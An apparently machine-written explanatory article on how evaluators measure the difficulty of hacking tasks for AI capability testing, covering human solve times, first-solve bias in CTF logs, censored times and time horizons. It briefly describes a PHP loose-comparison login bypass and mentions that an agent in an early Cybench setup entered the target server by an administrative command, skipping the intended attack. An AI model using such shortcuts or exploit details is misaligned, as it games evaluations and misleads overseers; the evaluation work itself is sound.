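# Measuring the difficulty of long hacking tasks by human solve times and expert baselines

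## What it means to say how long a hacking task is

Hacking tasks, also called offensive cybersecurity tasks, involve finding and using weaknesses in computer systems. People who evaluate AI systems commonly state the difficulty of such a task as the time a human expert would need to complete it. For example, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus Research found two AI models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, succeed half the time at tasks that would take human experts roughly three hours. This claim is only as reliable as the three-hour figure, and an expert's solve time can mean several things.

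### Challenges, exploits and ranges

Under a definition listed by NIST, the US standards agency, a vulnerability is a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that someone could exploit or accidentally trigger. An exploit is the input, program or series of actions that uses the weakness to get an attacker something they want, such as a password or control of a machine.

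In a capture-the-flag competition (CTF), teams break into prepared targets, called challenges, to find a secret string, the flag, that proves they succeeded. Zhang, Perry and colleagues describe a typical challenge in *Cybench*, a set of 40 tasks from four such competitions. A website asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. The solver has a copy of the site's files, one of which contains a working username and password that should not be there. The check on the one-time code is also flawed, because it uses a loose comparison in the programming language PHP. This converts values of different types before comparing them, so a solver can get through by sending the logical value "true" instead of a code. The flag is behind the login. The solver submits it and receives a 1 if it matches the stored answer and a 0 otherwise, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attack.

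A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack needs many linked steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one named "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that humans would need 20 hours to complete it. Success on a range can still depend on recovering a single string. In Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger defences, that string was the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the administrator account for the research part of the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

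Most hacking challenges have an intended solution because the organisers planted the weakness, so an expert estimating how long the attack takes can at least walk through that solution. Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. On a range like this, an expert has no solution to consult until somebody has broken in.

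### Why evaluators count in human time

Human solve time gives unlike tasks a common unit. A faulty login page, an obfuscated program and a 32-step network attack have little in common technically, but the time a person needs for each can be measured in hours. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) used solve times to put five separate benchmarks on one scale. The obvious alternative is to label tasks by difficulty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes its 50 challenges as 14 easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and 1 expert. Labels put tasks in order, but they don't show how far apart "medium" and "hard" are, or whether one supplier's "hard" is another's "medium".

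Time is also easy for people outside the field to understand. A minister who could not follow a reverse-engineering problem can picture a working day or a fortnight. AISI tracks the rate of progress partly to inform how governments prepare. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it defends timed human runs as a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives.

In 2024, human solve times also ordered tasks rather well by their difficulty for AI systems. Zhang and colleagues gave eight language models the 40 Cybench tasks, whose difficulty they measured by how long the first human team took in the original competition. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. But AISI calls such measures inexact predictors, because AI systems struggle with some tasks that people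 do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

The scale also has to be long enough for the claims people want to make with it. Real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts "many hours, days, or weeks", in AISI's words. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a patient attacker can also wait for favourable conditions, carry out reconnaissance, and recover and learn from failed attempts, which someone in a hurry cannot do. To check a warning that AI systems will soon run operations of several weeks without human help, an evaluator needs tasks of about that length, because such operations differ in kind from a very quick login bypass. The longest task in the suite AISI used to calculate its 2026 trend takes 12 hours, and the research non-profit METR, which developed the method on software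 tasks, marks its own measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Statements about weeks are therefore extrapolations, in large part because long tasks are scarce.

### Elapsed time, active time and person-hours

Suppose organisers release a challenge at noon and a team of five submits the flag at six in the evening. Each member worked on it for two hours and spent the rest of the afternoon on other challenges or at lunch. The elapsed time, or time on the clock, is 6 hours. The active time, or the time one person works, is 2 hours for each member. The person-hours, or active time summed over the team, come to 10. All three figures are correct, and the largest is five times the smallest.

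None of these figures gives the time one expert would have needed alone. If four team members tried approaches that failed while the fifth found the answer without their help, the fifth might have solved the task alone in two hours. If each member contributed different expertise, one person might need the full ten hours, plus time to learn what the others already knew.

Adding up hours can also make many short tasks look like one long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems, which METR counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times because many people could work on them in parallel. In METR's typical long task, each repair to a complex system reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. Many intrusions are plausibly like this, since what an attacker finds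 on one machine determines what to try on the next. The length thresholds therefore refer to one expert's active time on a connected piece of work: at least 8 hours for a long task, 16 for a multi-day task and 80, or two ordinary working weeks, for a multi-week task.

It is not always clear whether a published solve time is elapsed time or active time. In *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI systems, the average human solve time for the challenge "brig1" is 2,439.9 hours. That is believable as elapsed time, about 102 days, if people put the puzzle aside and came back to it, but not as active time, which would be 61 forty-hour weeks on one puzzle. A simpler challenge, "bear4", took people 41.6 hours on average, although 82% of them solved it and several models finished it in under two minutes. A reader who took the 41.6 hours as active time would conclude that those models had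 done a week's worth of human work.

Measurements of real break-ins have a similar problem. Security companies report dwell time, the number of days an attacker is in a network before detection, and the *Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* uses dwell times from the security firm Mandiant to sort intrusions by duration. Dwell time measures elapsed time, including time when the attacker is idle. An intruder who breaks in, waits three weeks and copies a database one evening has a long dwell time but may have worked for only a day.

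The AI system's running time is another separate quantity. On Zero Energy, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, Help Net Security reports. The network was the same for both, so the difference comes from the models. Neither number is a task time, meaning the human time that an evaluator assigns to a task as its difficulty, and neither measures how long a human team would have needed. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

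### What else a task time must specify

Even when task length is measured in active time, the figure still depends on whose time was measured, what that person knew and had available, where the task began and ended, and which statistic was used to combine several people's times.

Solve time can vary several-fold with skill alone. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares solve times on the same challenges for people of different skill levels. On one of them, CorpoFeed, beginners averaged 3.0 hours, intermediate players 1.69 and experts 0.62, so beginners took nearly five times as long as experts. Times also varied widely within a level. Among intermediate players, the standard deviation was 1.98 hours, larger than their average. A novice, a competitor who solves puzzles every weekend and a professional who specializes in attacking one kind of system are three different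 reference people.

Prior knowledge affects solve times even among professionals. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without context, as a new employee or a freelancer would. METR concludes that its times probably overestimate what a professional needs for equivalent work in their own job. For example, a penetration tester who broke into the same product last month has an advantage that isn't reflected in their years of experience.

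How long a task takes also depends on the tools the person has. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes its reference person unusually explicitly, in instructions to a language model that had to estimate times for Cybench tasks. The model was to imagine someone who had competed in several CTFs and was working alone without AI assistance, and to consider whether specialised tools would take time to set up. The condition about AI assistance has become important. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which novices and technical users found the harder CTF challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. RAND now thinks people without cyber expertise can solve all of those challenges by using an AI agent. If someone records a human time today without noting which AI tools the person had, that time could mostly reflect the tools.

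The task also needs an exact start and finish. In some ranges, AISI gives the attacker an initial foothold, which removes the time needed to get in. A design mistake can also change the starting point. Help Net Security reports that in Zero Energy, a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected services without first compromising the external machines. A human time for the intended attack would have measured a different, probably longer task than the one the models faced.

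Finally, a task's length depends on which statistic summarizes the solve times. Say three experts solve a challenge in 2, 4 and 12 hours. The fastest time is 2 hours, the median is 4 and the ordinary mean is 6. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three times multiplied together, is about 4.6. It is lower than the ordinary mean because it gives less weight to the one slow run. The first-solve time in *Cybench* (2024) is a fastest time. METR uses the geometric mean of successful runs, and in a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that switching to the ordinary mean would make average times about 25% longer.

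### From task times to time horizons

Task times for hacking come from three sources. Competition records show when teams submitted each flag. An expert baseline is a timed attempt at the task by a qualified person under recorded conditions. An expert estimate is an expert's judgement of how long the task would take. A single suite can combine these sources, as when AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest.

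Some attempts give only a lower limit on the solve time. If a participant is still working when an eight-hour limit expires, the evaluator knows only that the task takes that person more than eight hours. This is called a censored time, and a competition produces one whenever it closes before a team has solved a challenge. Leaving out these attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five experts try a task with an eight-hour limit. Three finish in 3, 5 and 7 hours, and two are still working when time runs out. The three successes average 5 hours, but the average for all five must be above 6.2 hours by an unknown amount.

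Once every task has a time, an evaluator can run an AI system on all of them and fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the task time at which the fitted success rate equals a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. For example, according to AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the model runs in AISI's test setup with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The doubling time is how long the horizon of the best systems takes to double. AISI put it at 4.7 months in February 2026.

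A model's horizon is a less reliable guide to its success on any single task than it seems. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's tasks. On the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

The horizon also depends on every choice made in producing the human times. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used a March 2025 competition to estimate that AI could solve challenges needing about an hour of effort from a median CTF participant. In June 2025, Peters estimated a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models. The tenfold gap may reflect differences in the tasks, the AI setups and the people used as a reference, as well as Peters giving each model only one attempt. Peters based many of his estimates on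 the times of the first teams to solve each challenge. In the discussion of his original post, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), he agreed that this could be a significant reason why his horizons were so far below METR's for software.

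## How hacking competitions yield solve times

A competition's log is mostly a list of teams, challenges and submission times. To get a task time from it, an evaluator must decide when the clock starts, which teams to include and how to turn their times into a single figure. These decisions can change the result considerably, as an invented example shows. An event runs from noon on Friday to noon on Sunday, and the organisers release one of its challenges at 4 p.m. on Friday.

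| Team | Opens the challenge | Submits the flag | Time from opening to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Friday, 4.05 p.m. | Friday, 6.05 p.m. | 2 hours |
| B | Friday, 8 p.m. | Friday, 9 p.m. | 1 hour |
| C | Friday, 5 p.m. | Saturday, 11 a.m. | 18 hours |
| D | Friday, 6 p.m. | Never | More than 42 hours |

Team A submitted first, so the first-solve time is 2 hours 5 minutes if the clock starts when the organisers release the challenge, and 6 hours 5 minutes if it starts when the event opens. Team B worked twice as fast but began later, so its time doesn't affect the first-solve time. The three teams that succeeded took a median of 2 hours from opening the challenge to submitting the flag. Including Team D raises the median to 10 hours, halfway between 2 and 18.

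### How Cybench collected first-solve times

The 40 tasks in *Cybench* have first-solve times between 2 minutes and 24 hours 54 minutes. Zhang and colleagues preferred these times to organisers' points because, in earlier collections, organisers set the points before any team had tried the challenges. One task had the highest difficulty rating in a collection from New York University's student-run contest, but Zhang and colleagues judged it comparable to a challenge elsewhere that the first team solved in 45 minutes.

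Seventeen of the tasks come from Cyber Apocalypse 2024, a contest that the hacking-training company Hack The Box organised for 4,493 teams. The contest website showed when each team had solved each challenge but didn't list first-solve times, so Zhang and colleagues copied by hand the timestamps of the eight teams that had solved every challenge. They subtracted the event's start time from each timestamp and kept the shortest of the eight times for each challenge.

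That minimum can be longer than the event's true first-solve time, but never shorter, because it leaves out 4,485 teams. Suppose a team of cryptographers breaks a cipher in three hours but never finishes the web challenges. If the fastest of the eight all-round teams submits the same flag after five hours, the task time is five hours. The researchers measured times from the start of the event because they found no sign that Hack The Box had released challenges in waves. If it did hold some back, the times for those challenges are too long, because they include hours when nobody could have worked on them.

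The records were better for the 12 tasks from the 2022 and 2023 editions of SekaiCTF, for which *Cybench* lists 981 teams. The organisers released challenges in several waves and posted each release in a channel on their public Discord chat server. Automated messages in the same channel announced the first solve of every challenge. Zhang and colleagues could therefore subtract the actual release time from the time of the first solve. A challenge released six hours into the event and solved two hours later has a solve time of 2 hours instead of 8.

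GlacierCTF, with nine tasks and 831 teams, also had automated announcements. Its organisers had confirmed that they released all tasks at once, so solve times could be measured correctly from the start of the event.

The last two tasks come from HKCert, a Hong Kong competition with more than 500 teams. Their solve times are partly guesses because the competition's Discord server had no automated record of first solves. For one task, "Back to the Past", the organisers announced 32 minutes into the event that ten teams had solved it. Zhang and colleagues used 32 minutes as the solve time, though the first of those teams had presumably finished earlier.

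The other HKCert task is MOTP, the login page with the flawed one-time code. An announcement 4 hours 52 minutes into the event credited four teams with the first solve. HKCert had released a second wave of challenges at the four-hour mark but hadn't said which ones. The organisers had labelled MOTP "easy", so Zhang and colleagues assumed it was in the second wave and recorded 52 minutes. If it was in the first wave, the correct figure is 292 minutes, more than five times as long. Their choice of figure therefore depended on an organiser's difficulty label, which first-solve times were meant to replace.

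MOTP's time of 52 minutes also became a headline result, as the longest first-solve time of any task solved in the main experiment. GPT-4o solved the task when the researchers gave it a series of guiding questions. Zhang and colleagues warned that this was hard to compare with the other results because the task came from a different competition. Competitions differ in which teams take part and in how the time is calculated.

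The researchers also used first-solve times to choose their tasks, so that difficulty would rise fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The spread from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours therefore reflects their selection and is weak evidence of how common long challenges are in competitions. In an additional analysis, they weighted each task by the base-2 logarithm of its time in minutes, so a 2-minute task counts as 1 and the longest task as about 10.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had solved 17.5% of the tasks without guidance, scored 8.4% with these weights. The logarithm also reduces the effect of errors in the times. For MOTP, replacing 52 minutes with 292 would raise the weight from 5.7 to 8.2.

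### Starting the clock when a team opens the challenge

Solve times measured from the start of an event or the release of a challenge include any time a team spent on other things. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that when it entered Claude in a Hack The Box contest between AI systems and people, the researcher responsible started Claude 32 minutes late. If Claude solved a challenge in its first five minutes, the log would show 37 minutes. Anthropic knew the length of the delay, so it could replot the results as if Claude had started on time. Nobody can make that correction from submission times alone for a human team that arrived late or spent its first six hours on other challenges.

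Hack The Box also times each participant separately, measuring how long the median participant takes from first accessing a challenge to submitting the flag. According to its guide for players, *What is a CTF?*, some challenges consist only of files to download. For others, the team starts a server on the platform and receives an address to attack, often with a copy of the source code running on that server. The platform can start timing when a participant downloads the files or starts the server.

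This removes the hours before a team turned to the challenge, but the result is still elapsed time, which includes any lunch, sleep or work on other challenges after that. The clock can also start too early. Hack The Box says the platform doesn't limit how many of these servers a team can run at once, so an organised team could start them all in the first few minutes and divide the work afterwards. Every challenge would then have almost the same starting time, and the result would be little better than timing from the start of the event. This is harder to do with challenges that use full virtual machines, because the number of those is limited.

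In a team event, the measured solve time also depends on whose first access counts. Suppose one member downloads the files at 1 p.m., makes no progress and gives up, and a teammate starts at 7 p.m. and finds the flag by 8. The solve time is seven hours if measured from the team's first access, but one hour if measured from the teammate's start. On Hack The Box, all members of a team share the same server and are notified when someone starts it, so there might be no separate record of when the teammate started.

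Both measures stop when a team submits the flag, which may be some time after it solves the challenge. A team may hold back its flags for strategic reasons, which players call flag hoarding. Competitions often discourage this with extra points, prizes or prestige for the first team to solve a challenge. Hack The Box doesn't award such bonuses under its current scoring system. Instead, a challenge might start with 300 base points and 700 bonus points, and lose value as more participants solve it. The company says this prevents hoarding. If two teams tie, the one that submitted its final flag first wins, which gives teams a reason to finish early but not to hurry with any particular challenge.

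### Choosing which teams count as experts

In May 2025, Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, published a study that applied the first-access measure to that year's Cyber Apocalypse. AI teams had competed there on the same challenges as people, so Palisade could compare each challenge's human solve time with whether an AI team had solved it. Of the 8,129 registered teams, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. The other 4,135, just over half, have no solve times. Some presumably never took part, while others tried and failed, and these totals don't separate the two groups.

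The median time of everyone who solved a challenge describes typical competitors, many of whom are not experts. Palisade therefore used the median time of only a top percentage of teams for each challenge. No rank clearly separates experts from other competitors, so Palisade repeated the analysis with different percentages to see how much the choice mattered. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reproduces a version of the resulting graph that treats the top 1% as experts. The graph's scale of median human times runs from 5 minutes to 40 hours, and the fitted AI success rate falls to 50% at 1.3 hours.

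A 1% share is about 81 teams when taken from all registered teams, but only about 40 when taken from those that solved at least one challenge. A smaller share brings the reference group closer to what most people mean by an expert, but it leaves fewer solve times for each challenge. If 10 of the 40 teams solve a hard challenge, its task time is the median of 10 solve times.

The ranking also reflects more than individual skill, because a team can solve more challenges by having more people or working through the night. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), many of the top human teams in an earlier 48-hour contest organised with Palisade had five members working together. The median time of such teams measures how long a strong group took, but not how much work each person did.

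The median covers only teams that submitted the flag, so it leaves out everyone who opened the challenge and failed. This matters most for hard challenges, where failures are common. A median could include failed attempts as long as more than half the teams succeed, because it depends only on the order of the times. Team D in the example could have needed 43 hours or 400, and the median of the four teams would still be 10 hours. If more than half the teams fail, the median itself is a censored time.

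Competition logs make it hard to set a lower limit on the solve time of a team that never found the flag. A team that opened the files on Friday and still had no flag on Sunday may have worked on the challenge all weekend, or may have looked at it for five minutes and moved on. Counting both as failed attempts of 42 hours would badly overstate the second team's effort, but dropping both would discard the first team's. Restricting the sample to top teams reduces this problem because they fail less often, but doesn't solve it for the hardest challenges.

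### What the two kinds of record contain

The two measures compare as follows.

| | First-solve time in *Cybench* | Median time from first access |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Start of the event or release of the challenge | First download of the files or start of the server |
| Whose time | One team, which may differ from challenge to challenge | Teams in the chosen share that solved the challenge |
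| Statistic | Minimum | Median |
| What is missing | When the team began, its breaks and size, and all slower or failed attempts | Breaks, work on other challenges, team size and failed attempts |
| Data needed | Public announcements or leaderboards | The platform's record of when teams opened challenges |

Neither measure gives the active time of one expert. A first-solve time can be longer because it includes waiting, or shorter because several people may work together and only the fastest team counts. The first-access measure includes less waiting and doesn't depend on one exceptional team, but it requires data beyond submission times.

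The name of a statistic may not make clear when the timing starts. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*, a 2026 brief about another of the company's competitions, gives a "median recorded time-to-solve" of 1,564 minutes for 2024, 978 for 2025 and 827 for 2026. The company counts these minutes from the start of the event, although the name sounds like the first-access measure. A team that opens a challenge on the second morning and solves it in ten minutes could therefore contribute a time of more than 20 hours. Hack The Box describes the figures as directional signals because the number and mix of challenges changed over the period.

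Competition records have major advantages. An evaluator only has to collect them, at almost no expense, because the participants have already done the work. The four competitions that *Cybench* draws on attracted more than 6,800 teams by its counts, far more people than any evaluator could pay to sit timed tests. First-solve times are also usually public, so an outsider can check them. *Cybench* describes its HKCert estimates in enough detail for a reader to reach a different figure.

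Participants also have little reason to work slowly, since they choose to compete, often for prizes and almost always for standing among their peers. Some persist for a long time. The longest challenge in *Cybench*, "Robust CBC", requires several cryptographic insights, and a team submitted its flag almost 25 hours after the clock started. That solve also showed that the challenge was possible, which a designer's estimate can't do.

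To use these times for AI systems, an evaluator has to rebuild the challenge without changing it. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every task to confirm that it still worked. But their first version ran the target server in the same environment as the AI agent, and the agent used an administrative command to enter the server. They then moved the server so that the agent, like the original competitors, could reach it only over the network. Otherwise, they would have matched the human time for a difficult attack with an AI success at a trivial one.

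Another disadvantage of public challenges is that their solutions can end up in a model's training data. *Cybench* cites a test on the New York University contest in which Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The human times for 2022 may be good, but if an AI system was trained on the solutions, its results would be weak evidence that it can solve new challenges that take humans as long.

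### AI assistance in newer logs

AI probably had little effect on the longer human times in Cybench. Its competitions ran from 2022 to early 2024, when AI agents could not yet help much on hard challenges, judging by tests that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2024. That assumption no longer holds for new competitions. Evaluators would take expert times from the top teams, and in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 had an account designated for an AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

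Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags in that event, but that figure leaves out competitors who asked a chatbot for help and submitted the flag from their own account. Their solves appear on the same scoreboard as unaided ones, so AI may have affected the times more than the figure suggests. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a split among players, some of whom treat skilful use of AI as part of the contest while others regard an AI solve as counterfeit.

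In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of competition data from a security academy at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2026, the median time to a first solve of a hard challenge was 5 minutes. They argue that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. A solve time from such a log could reflect the students' AI tools more than the difficulty of the challenge.

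Separate tracks for human-only and AI-assisted teams could again provide human solve times, if organisers can enforce the rules. In November 2025, Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition gave both kinds of team the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security reports that the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster, although only a human team solved all 36. If an evaluator had pooled the two groups and used the first solve of each challenge as the human time, many of those times could have been several times too short.

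## Why the first solve misstates an expert's effort

A task time should approximate how long a typical expert, working alone, would spend on the task. First-solve times can overstate or understate this, and the relative size of the two errors changes with the difficulty of the challenge.

### The fastest of many attempts

When more teams enter a competition, first-solve times fall even if no team gets any better. To see by how much, suppose that n teams start a challenge at the same moment and work independently. Let F(t) be the probability that any one team has solved it by time t. The probability that one team is still working at that time is 1 − F(t), so the probability that all n are still working is (1 − F(t))^n. The median first-solve time, m, is the time at which this probability is one half:

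(1 − F(m))^n = 0.5, so F(m) = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

The median first-solve time among n teams is the 1 − 0.5^(1/n) quantile of the distribution of solve times. With ten teams, that is the 6.7th percentile, so a single team would have a 6.7% chance of finishing that quickly.

Converting the quantile to hours requires assuming a distribution of solve times. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a natural choice because it allows for a few very slow teams. Suppose the median is 10 hours and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 1, so that about two-thirds of teams take between 3.7 and 27 hours. Then m = 10 × e^z hours, where z is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction 1 − 0.5^(1/n) of the area to its left.

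| Teams | Quantile | z | Median first-solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 6.7% | −1.50 | 2.2 hours |
| 100 | 0.69% | −2.46 | 51 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | −3.20 | 25 minutes |

The challenge is equally hard in every row. With 1,000 teams, an evaluator who used the first-solve time would underestimate the median team's solve time by a factor of 24.

Each further increase in the number of teams reduces the first-solve time by less. The smallest competition in *Cybench* had about 500 teams, and the largest had 4,493. In this example, going from the smallest to the largest reduces the median first-solve time from 30 minutes to 16.

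The spread of solve times matters more. With 1,000 teams, the median first solve comes after 2 hours if the standard deviation of log solve times is 0.5 instead of 1, and after 5 minutes if it is 1.5. A value near 1 seems realistic for at least one challenge, CorpoFeed, where the spread among intermediate players corresponds to 0.93 if their times were lognormal.

### What the independence assumption leaves out

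The formula should count only the teams that seriously attempted the challenge, which can be far fewer than the number that registered. In the March 2025 contest between AI systems and people, 403 teams registered and only 158 solved anything, according to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Anthropic reports that about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF, a much harder competition, solved no challenges. A difficult challenge at an event with a thousand teams may have had ten serious attempts.

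The teams also differ in skill. When Palisade asked the fast human teams in the March contest how they had kept up with AI agents, the teams credited long experience as professional CTF players and familiarity with the standard techniques. The first solver is therefore probably a contest specialist. But the median team in an open competition may be well below expert level, in which case the first solve time is closer to a typical expert's time than to the median team's.

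Anything that affects every team at once makes their solve times less independent. A misleading description slows everybody down, and a published solution to a similar puzzle helps everybody who finds it. If such shared causes accounted for half of the variance in the logarithms of the times, the median first solve among 100 teams would come after about 1.7 hours instead of 51 minutes, because the teams would differ less from one another and the fastest would be less far ahead.

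Teams may also depend on each other more directly. In the 2025 Pointer Overflow competition, which lasted 64 days, the top three teams reached the maximum score within about a minute of each other. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) suggests that these teams had run out of solvable challenges. That would explain why they stopped, but not why they finished so close together. A late release or a shared answer could explain the timing, and in either case the three final times would not be independent measurements of difficulty.

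Finally, a lognormal distribution allows solve times arbitrarily close to zero, but people need some time to read the files, write an exploit and submit the flag. This minimum limits how far adding competitors can shorten the first-solve time of an easy challenge.

### How the objection applied to Peters's horizons

After Peters shared his 2025 results on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that Cybench's first-solve times are hard to compare with other human times because each is the fastest time in some group, not the time an expert would typically take.

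Peters agreed, and added that the problem went beyond Cybench. He had kept the great majority of Cybench's first-solve times as task times, then used Cybench tasks as reference points when estimating times for two other collections of CTF challenges with a language model's help. If the first-solve times were too short, the estimates for challenges with no recorded solve would probably be too short as well.

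Peters accepted that this bias may have lowered his time horizons. The best models had horizons of about 6 minutes on his tasks, compared with about 60 minutes on METR's software tasks. In the lognormal example, the fastest of 65 equally skilled teams is ten times faster than the median team, so the bias could explain the whole gap. However, differences in the tasks and test conditions may also have contributed.

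In his plan for a follow-up, Peters proposed paying a security expert to estimate task times and reconciling the estimates with any available first-solve times. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* that the published work drew on a study with 10 professional security practitioners.

### Several people behind one time

A team that divides a challenge among its members finishes sooner than one member would alone, but a team can also finish sooner without sharing any work. Suppose five experts each attempt the challenge separately, with the same distribution of times as before. The median time until one of them succeeds is 3.2 hours. By then the team has spent 16 person-hours, although a typical expert working alone would need 10. The elapsed time is far less than a typical expert's effort, and the person-hours are more because they include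 four unfinished attempts.

If the members instead take different challenges, each solve time belongs to one person, and team size doesn't directly affect it. Team sizes also vary, and the 18,369 players in Cyber Apocalypse 2025 averaged only 2.3 per team. Dividing or multiplying every first-solve time by a standard team size would therefore introduce new errors.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, measures task length in team time. It defines an AI system's "hacking horizon" as the period T for which the system can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional five-person team time T. In the scenario, the leading American company's AI has a hacking horizon of 400 hours in August 2027. For a team of five, that is 2,000 person-hours, or fifty forty-hour weeks of one person's work. Mistaking the horizon for one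 person's time would give only ten weeks.

Dean divides those 2,000 person-hours by 8 to say that the AI can match a top team of 250 hackers working for a day. Dividing by 200 gives a team of 10 working for 200 hours. These conversions assume people and hours are interchangeable. Dean recognises that performance per person may fall as a team grows, while specialisation and parallel work may help, and assumes these effects roughly cancel. That seems doubtful when each step of an attack depends on what the last one revealed, because the 250 people can't start a step until the previous one is done.

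The same ambiguity affects shorter solve times. A task that takes the team 5 hours could take one expert 5 hours or 25, depending on how much the team members help each other. It might therefore be too short to count as long, or it might be a multi-day task.

To connect this unit to Cybench, Dean assumes that success is easier on the contest tasks used for first-solve times than in real operations. Contest organisers choose solvable problems, whereas a real team might have to try about five equally slow approaches before one worked. Dean therefore maps complete success on challenges with 25-hour first solves to a hacking horizon of 5 hours. Converting those 5 team-hours into person-hours gives 25 again only because both factors happen to be five. Neither factor corrects for the first solve being the fastest of many attempts.

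### Hours spent on something else

Late starts, sleep and work on other challenges make first-solve times too long.

The Pointer Overflow competition provides an extreme example of a late start. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, of the company Alias Robotics, entered their AI agent CAI on day 51. It solved 44 challenges in 8.5 hours, or one every 12 minutes on average. If the clock starts when the event opened, each solve took more than 1,200 hours.

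Even a short delay can matter when challenges are easy. Anthropic calculated that starting 32 minutes late in the contest against people dropped Claude from 22nd place to 30th. Claude and the fastest human team solved challenges at about the same pace for roughly their first 17 minutes of work, a shorter time than the delay.

One team's delay affects the first-solve time, though, only if no other team solves the challenge sooner. In a large competition, somebody will probably open each easy challenge within minutes. Hard challenges are more likely to be delayed, because a team that wants points quickly has reason to solve the easy ones first. If the strongest teams all spend six hours on easy challenges and one of them then solves the hard one in five hours, the first-solve time is 11 hours.

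Sleep also adds more to long times than to short ones. A team can solve a two-hour challenge without stopping to sleep. Cybench's longest first solve took 24 hours 54 minutes. If one person did it and slept for eight of those hours, they had less than 17 hours for that challenge and everything else in the competition.

Publishing one challenge at a time reduces the delay from other work. Hack The Box does this with its weekly "machines", complete computer systems that players must break into and take over. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* analyses first-solve times for 423 of them. For machines released before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the median time from release to full control was 55 minutes for those rated "easy" and 15.4 hours for those rated "insane", the highest difficulty. Players could attack these machines as soon as they appeared, but the longer times probably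 include sleep.

### The ceiling set by the event's end

A competition records only the solves that happen before it closes, so a 48-hour event can't produce a first-solve time longer than 48 hours. An expert who sleeps eight hours a night can work for at most 32 of those hours, so one person can't complete an 80-hour task. A team of five might, if the work divides well, but the recorded time would still be less than 48 hours.

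The ceiling also biases which hard challenges have a recorded time. Suppose two challenges are equally difficult, and the fastest team would need about 48 hours for each, depending on luck. A lucky team solves the first in 40 hours, and no one solves the second. A benchmark built from first-solve times would include the first challenge at 40 hours and omit the second. On average, the challenges it included would look easier than the full set.

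An unsolved challenge has no first-solve time. In the 48-hour Dragos OT CTF 2025, a competition about industrial control systems, none of the more than 1,200 teams solved "Kiddy Tags – 1", according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. This doesn't show that the challenge takes an expert more than 48 hours of work, because the strongest teams may have given up early or the challenge may have had a defect. It was also worth only 600 points, while another challenge was worth 1,000.

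Longer events allow for longer solve times, but the elapsed times are harder to interpret. A solve on day 40 of Pointer Overflow could have taken weeks of work or one evening.

### AI among the competitors

Since 2025, the first solver has sometimes been an AI system. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that in the March contest against people, CAI solved a challenge called ThreeKeys four minutes before the human team M53. CAI had entered openly as an AI team, so an evaluator who wanted the human first-solve time could use M53's result. Using CAI's time instead would make little difference.

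At that stage, agents mainly affected the easier challenges. In June 2025, Claude entered Airbnb's competition for technology companies and solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour, but only two more over the next two days. It had solved none at PlaidCTF or in the DEF CON qualifier that April.

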